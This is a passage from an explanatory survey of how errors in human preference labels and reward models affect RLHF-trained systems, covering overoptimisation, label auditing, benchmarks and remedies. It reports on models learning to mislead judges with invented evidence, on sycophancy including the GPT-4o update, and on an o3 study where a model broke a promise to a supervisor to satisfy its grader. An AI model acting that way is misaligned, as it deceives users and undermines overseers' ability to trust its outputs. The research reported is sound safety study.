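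The theory also assumes that judges choose the better output at least half the time on every kind of pair. This assumption is why learning the judges' order brings the model closer to the true order, and a shared mistake violates it. When only 10% of judges notice the error in the polished answer, 57% choose that answer. A model that reproduces the majority's order perfectly then ranks the wrong answer first, whether the developer used a classifier or Bradley-Terry.

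Even where the assumption holds, the paper's guarantee is loose. With both error parameters set at 0.05, it ensures that a model orders 75% of pairs correctly only if the model matches 99.75% of the labels and the judges are right more than 97% of the time on every pair.

### Tracing errors to individual labels

Once a relabelled sample shows that something is wrong, the developer still has to find the labels responsible. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to comparisons. They start with a small set of trusted comparisons and estimate how much each training label $d_i$ raises or lowers the loss on that set:

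$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

Each gradient $\nabla$ shows how the loss changes with the model's parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means giving the label more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted comparisons.

The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second version they reversed 4.2% to favour flattery. Given one reversed and one untouched label, the method ranked the reversed label as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. The other scoring methods did so about 60% of the time. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough if they resembled the training data, but when they came from a different dataset, the figure for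 length fell to 62%.

They then applied the method to the original labels. People who reviewed the 100 labels it ranked most harmful judged 47 to be wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method found bad labels several times faster than random checking would, but reversing every label it flagged would have spoiled nearly as many as it corrected. The choice of trusted comparisons also affects which labels the method flags. The ones used here all favoured concise answers, so a judge who sincerely prefers detail would look harmful.

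A second experiment used influence functions to guide a simulated non-expert, "Bob", with labels from a simulated expert, "Alice". Both scored each answer as a weighted sum of its correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob used the wrong weights. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and Alice 432. A program used Alice's labels to sort Bob's into helpful and harmful ones, then adjusted Bob's weights to fit the difference between the two groups. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%.

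Unlike a typical non-expert, Bob knows exactly how correct every answer is, because he and Alice read the same correctness scores. He only needs to learn how much correctness should count. Someone who can't recognise a wrong dose won't benefit from learning to care more about doses. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real experts and non-experts might score the same quality differently, and that people are unlikely to update their strategy from thousands of influence values. Showing a non-expert a few harmful labels alongside an expert's explanation might work better, but they did not test it.

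### What checking the labels adds

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the clearest evidence that the information behind a label matters more than the number of labels. Its developers gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and trained on the 26 million that passed their checks. In an earlier trial, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the small starting set did not improve the results. Training on 290,000 checked comparisons, 1.8% of the data in that trial, was enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

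The researchers also tested how much the judges needed to know, starting from a model that averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks.

| What the human judges had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for checking | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of labels came from a different subset of the data, and the subsets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided judgement may be noise. The gain from the full procedure, which required judges to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, is much too large to be noise. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points.

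In the later, automatic stage, the program kept a comparison without further checks whenever the current reward model's prediction matched the label. If the model had already learned a misconception, labels containing the same misconception would pass.

### Do benchmark scores predict results after training?

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of outputs with known or agreed verdicts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The benchmark can serve partly as a ready-made sample of verdicts from better-informed judges, since programs or people checked many of them. But the verdicts on factual accuracy came from agreement between two language models, so any error they shared would become part of the answer key.

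Scores on this benchmark predicted best-of-N results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models between a model's score and the quality of the answer it picked from 16. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which started with an average score of 54.1 on other tests. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring ones hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the one being trained.

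More recent results are similar. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore mistakes that should do little harm. They measured improvement with another reward model, not with people. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that higher scores on the original RewardBench did not necessarily improve chat performance, and that its smallest reward model tended to reward longer answers.

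A model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as picking the correct answer because it is longer. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts. The accuracy of the verdicts correlated only weakly with results after training. On one benchmark, a score that also included whether the explanation was sound had a correlation of 0.95 with those results.

A high benchmark score also does not show that a reward model fits a particular group of judges. The Skywork model that leads Malik and colleagues' table, with 84.1, predicted 58.8% of the clear preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Always choosing the answer written without the user's personal details would have predicted 55.0% of them. When the researchers gave the Skywork model those details, it chose the personalised answer 81% of the time, while the users chose it 45% of the time. *Personalized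 RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with results after training than those of other benchmarks.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs a good benchmark score to work well in reinforcement learning, but that a good score doesn't guarantee it will. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model.

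## Training a system on the reward model

An error in a reward model has an effect only once a developer trains a system on the scores. Training searches for outputs that score highly, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them, and a more intensive search finds more of the overrated ones.

In the earlier example of the polished wrong answer, judges valued correctness at 3 and each unit of polish at 0.5. Many of them missed the error, so the fitted reward model gave correctness a weight of only 0.89, though its weight for polish was right. It therefore scores a plain correct answer at 0.89 and a wrong answer with two units of polish at 1. By the judges' own values, the correct answer is worth 3 and the wrong one 1, and 88% of judges who saw the error would choose the correct answer.

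Suppose a system gives the plain correct answer 90% of the time and the polished wrong one 10% of the time. If the developer uses best-of-N sampling, the wrong answer wins whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^N$.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the wrong one wins | Average score | Average value to the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 2.80 |
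| 4 | 34% | 0.93 | 2.31 |
| 16 | 81% | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score rises by a tenth of a point while the value falls by almost two-thirds. The wrong answer scores only 0.11 higher than the correct one, but best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring answer, however small the margin. If the fitted reward for correctness had been 1.01, the correct answer would have scored higher, and sampling 16 answers would have removed nearly all the mistakes.

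Reinforcement learning gets to the same place by degrees. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of output $y$ and $\lambda$ is larger when the penalty is lighter. In the example, half of the answers are wrong when $\lambda$ is 20, and 96% are wrong when it is 50.

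The harm depends on what the system can write. An answer that is both correct and polished scores 1.89, more than the other two, so the misreading may do no damage on easy questions. The misreading matters on questions where the system often can't find the right answer but can always add polish.

### Endless rallies and overoptimisation curves

Christiano and colleagues saw an early version of this in 2017, when they tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The early clips showed little skilled play, so the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the agent then maximised that part. Labelling mistakes were not the cause, because the synthetic judge supplied the labels.

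Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

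They measured drift from the starting model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in units called nats. If $d$ is its square root, the large model's score under best-of-N sampling closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the bracket. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

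Gao and colleagues offer two explanations, one for each term. The first is random error in the scores. If this error varies as much as real quality does, an output that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Error of this kind would make quality rise more slowly than the score, but would never make it fall on its own. The second explanation is that training moves the system towards outputs unlike any in the labelled data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They think the second effect causes most of the decline.

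Larger reward models and more labels both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model started with a higher score and gained less, but overoptimised by about the same amount.

In this experiment the large model's choices are correct by definition, so the curves show the effect of a reward model fitting its labels imperfectly but not the effect of any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues identify that gap as a second source of overoptimisation and say that leaving it out is the main limitation of their work.

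*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, such as Direct Preference Optimization. GPT-4 judged the outputs in place of people, so the result does not show whether the formula holds for human judgments. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

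Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $M$ comparisons and a drift of $K$ nats can improve the average response by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

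where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of a set of random draws improves very slowly as the set grows. Taken at face value, a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by about 40%, and doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and much smaller reward models. The best gain rose with the square root of $\log M$ almost exactly as predicted. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several tests, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. The result also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. They did not test systematic errors, such as a mistake that many labelers share. Such errors would lower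 the ceiling further, because extra labels would bring the reward model closer to the wrong target.

### Judges who approve more and notice less

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how optimisation affects real judges. They trained language models on two tasks and had people evaluate outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

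The 35 judges of the reading task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could see the passage but had only three minutes, and most people would need fifteen to read it. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

The reading task used two reward models, one trained on votes from the public site Arena and the other on people's judgements of arguments about passages like those in the task. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

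| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the second row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Judges put in at least as much effort as before. Reading judges used their full three minutes both times, and programming judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

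Changes in the outputs explain the judges' errors. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and included invented evidence that people found more convincing. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on simple tests, which these programs tended to pass. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

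These results are commonly cited as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found reasons to doubt that the training was ordinary. In the reading task, the program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. In a repeat of the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

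Chandna and colleagues then reran the Arena version with a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. The programming task has milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

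Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges don't have time to check long texts. Their paper does not mention it. The reading results are still informative about an extreme case, in which the system can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it. Training then improves only the argument, making it more convincing to people as well as to the reward model. But the size of the effect is little evidence of what happens when the system can find the right answer during training.

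### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It is the best-documented failure of this kind in systems the public has used. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in several commercial assistants and traced part of it to people's comparisons. According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win in existing preference data. Sharma and colleagues also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out, however, that the model was instructed to deceive in the tests with people. Those tests therefore show that such answers can win, but not how often they arise.

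A mild preference for agreement needn't make a system more sycophantic, because judges also like accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. For a prompt that contains a false belief, training increases agreement exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r} \mid \text{agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r} \mid \text{corrects}\big]$$

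Both averages are over the starting model's responses. When $\lambda$ is small, this is nearly the same as comparing the average score of each kind of response. When $\lambda$ is large, a few exceptionally high scores can outweigh all the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Most agreeing responses score 0, but one in twenty is charming enough to score 3. Corrections therefore have a much higher average score, 1 compared with 0.15.

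| Strength of training ($\lambda$) | Responses that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 97% |

With the same reward model, light training reduces sycophancy but heavier training makes it nearly universal. A developer who tested only an early version would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy. If the starting model almost never agreed with the user's false belief, training would have much less sycophancy to amplify.

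Shapira and colleagues also trace the higher scores for agreement to the labels. Under Bradley-Terry and similar choice models, a particular kind of bias in the judges' comparisons predicts whether the fitted scores are higher for agreement. In their experiments, this difference in reward was common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

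The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said the new ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users can favour agreeable responses.

The company's checks failed in a way one would expect from the last section. The new model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users liked it. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that the model has learned to please them too much. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised that behaviour problems can block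 a release even when the numbers look good.

### Following the grader

A sycophantic system may have learned only that agreeable answers score well. A more capable system could form beliefs about whoever or whatever is scoring it and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, using versions saved at four points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

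A system that aims to satisfy its grader behaves like one that aims to do what its developer intends as long as the grader and developer prefer the same thing. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy each of an early and a late version on thousands of invented documents in which the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with the two preferences swapped. Any difference in behaviour between the two copies of a version shows whose preference influences it more.

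In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after it was given documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had also broken the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so the large change came from the documents about rewarding honesty.

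Højmark and colleagues ran the same kind of test on all four versions, using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the versions' tendency to follow the grader over users or leadership grew during training, while the balance between users and leadership changed little. The trend was clear in some sets but doubtful in others.

The study used an automated program to score code, with no reward model fitted to people's choices. If the same tendency arose under such a reward model, a system could use what it already knows about hurried non-experts, for example that they seldom check references, without first discovering it by trial and error. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can do this.

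### Which step failed?

Few of these cases involve people's comparisons, though they are often cited together as failures of learning from human feedback. The Pong labels came from a program that never errs, and the labels for the overoptimisation curves came from larger reward models. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs based on two easy tests. In the GPT-4o case, the new signal came from users' ratings of single responses. OpenAI does not say what its main reward signal consisted of, but if it included comparisons, they had been helping to restrain the sycophancy.

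Sharma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about judges, because they looked at which responses people chose. But a judge may choose an agreeable answer because they like agreement or because they believe the answer is true. Bradley-Terry treats both choices as a liking for agreement, which misreads the second. None of these studies measured how much of the damage comes from that assumption. Doing so would mean fitting two choice models to the same labels, training a system on each, and having well-informed judges compare the results.

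### Fresh labels during training

The remedy for the Pong failure was to keep collecting labels as the agent improved. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this should help. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with new labels, the final score under reinforcement learning is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round sum to $d$. The extra rounds recover some of the loss from unfamiliar outputs but none of the loss from noise.

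Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model and a larger reward model as the judge. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Adding the new labels to all the old ones worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original language model was safest, because systems that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

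Fresh labels cover outputs that judges haven't seen yet. They don't help with errors that judges can't detect, and may make them worse. There were no such errors for the simulated judge in this study. If training makes mistakes harder to spot, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, each new round of labels will favour wrong answers more.

### Limits on drift

The standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, because the large model's score at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted distance grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, to avoid missing possible gains while limiting the risk of overoptimisation.

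Drift is a poor measure of harm when the starting model already makes the mistake. In the example at the start of this section, replacing every correct answer with the wrong one takes only 2.3 nats of drift, while Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiments reached 10 nats. To keep the error rate on that question below 20%, a developer would have to keep drift under 0.05 nats, leaving the model little room to improve.

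Knowing when to stop training is also difficult. In the experiments with simulated judges, researchers could see when the true score started to fall. A developer who relies on the original judges may not see this decline, because people who miss the errors keep approving the outputs. Detecting it would require better-informed judges to evaluate samples during training.

### Cautious scores and targeted penalties

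Another approach is to train several reward models and give each output a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. If three reward models give an unfamiliar output 3.0, 2.5 and 0.2, the average is 1.9 but the lowest is 0.2, so a system trained on the lowest score gains little by producing that output. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which such methods reduced overoptimisation, though the title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper states that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score and averaging their parameters. None did as well as training one reward model on all the labels.

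Taking the minimum score across several reward models helps when the models disagree, but models trained on the same judges' labels won't disagree about a mistake those judges share. If they score a polished wrong answer at 0.98, 1.00 and 1.03 and a plain correct one at 0.87, 0.89 and 0.91, the wrong answer still has the higher minimum.

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy for one bias, sycophancy. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, they find the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Training can reach this policy by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. The developer has to know which bias to look for, and has to be able to tell when the user's belief is false, because otherwise the penalty also falls on responses that agree with users who are right.

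### Asking after the consequences

Judges usually rate an output before its consequences are known. A shopper may be delighted with a chatbot's advice, then find out a week later that the product lacks a feature they needed. *RLHS* (2025) argues that rewarding immediate satisfaction gives a chatbot an incentive to manipulate users' expectations. It proposes using a world model to simulate what happens when the user acts on the advice. The user, or a language model playing the user, rates the conversation only after seeing the simulated outcome.

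Of the remedies here, only this one gives non-experts information they lacked. A shopper who can't assess a technical specification can still tell whether the product does what they need. It also removes the need to predict, which made judges' choices between short segments of behaviour so hard to interpret.

The difficulty moves to the simulator, which needs information the judge lacked. A developer with the product catalogue can easily simulate whether a product has a certain feature, but simulating what a wrong dose does to a patient requires medical knowledge that a program could have used to mark the answer wrong directly. If the simulated outcome is wrong, judges will rate it in good faith, and the reward model will learn from their ratings. Real outcomes avoid this problem, but many arrive too late or never reach the developer, and some are too dangerous to wait for.
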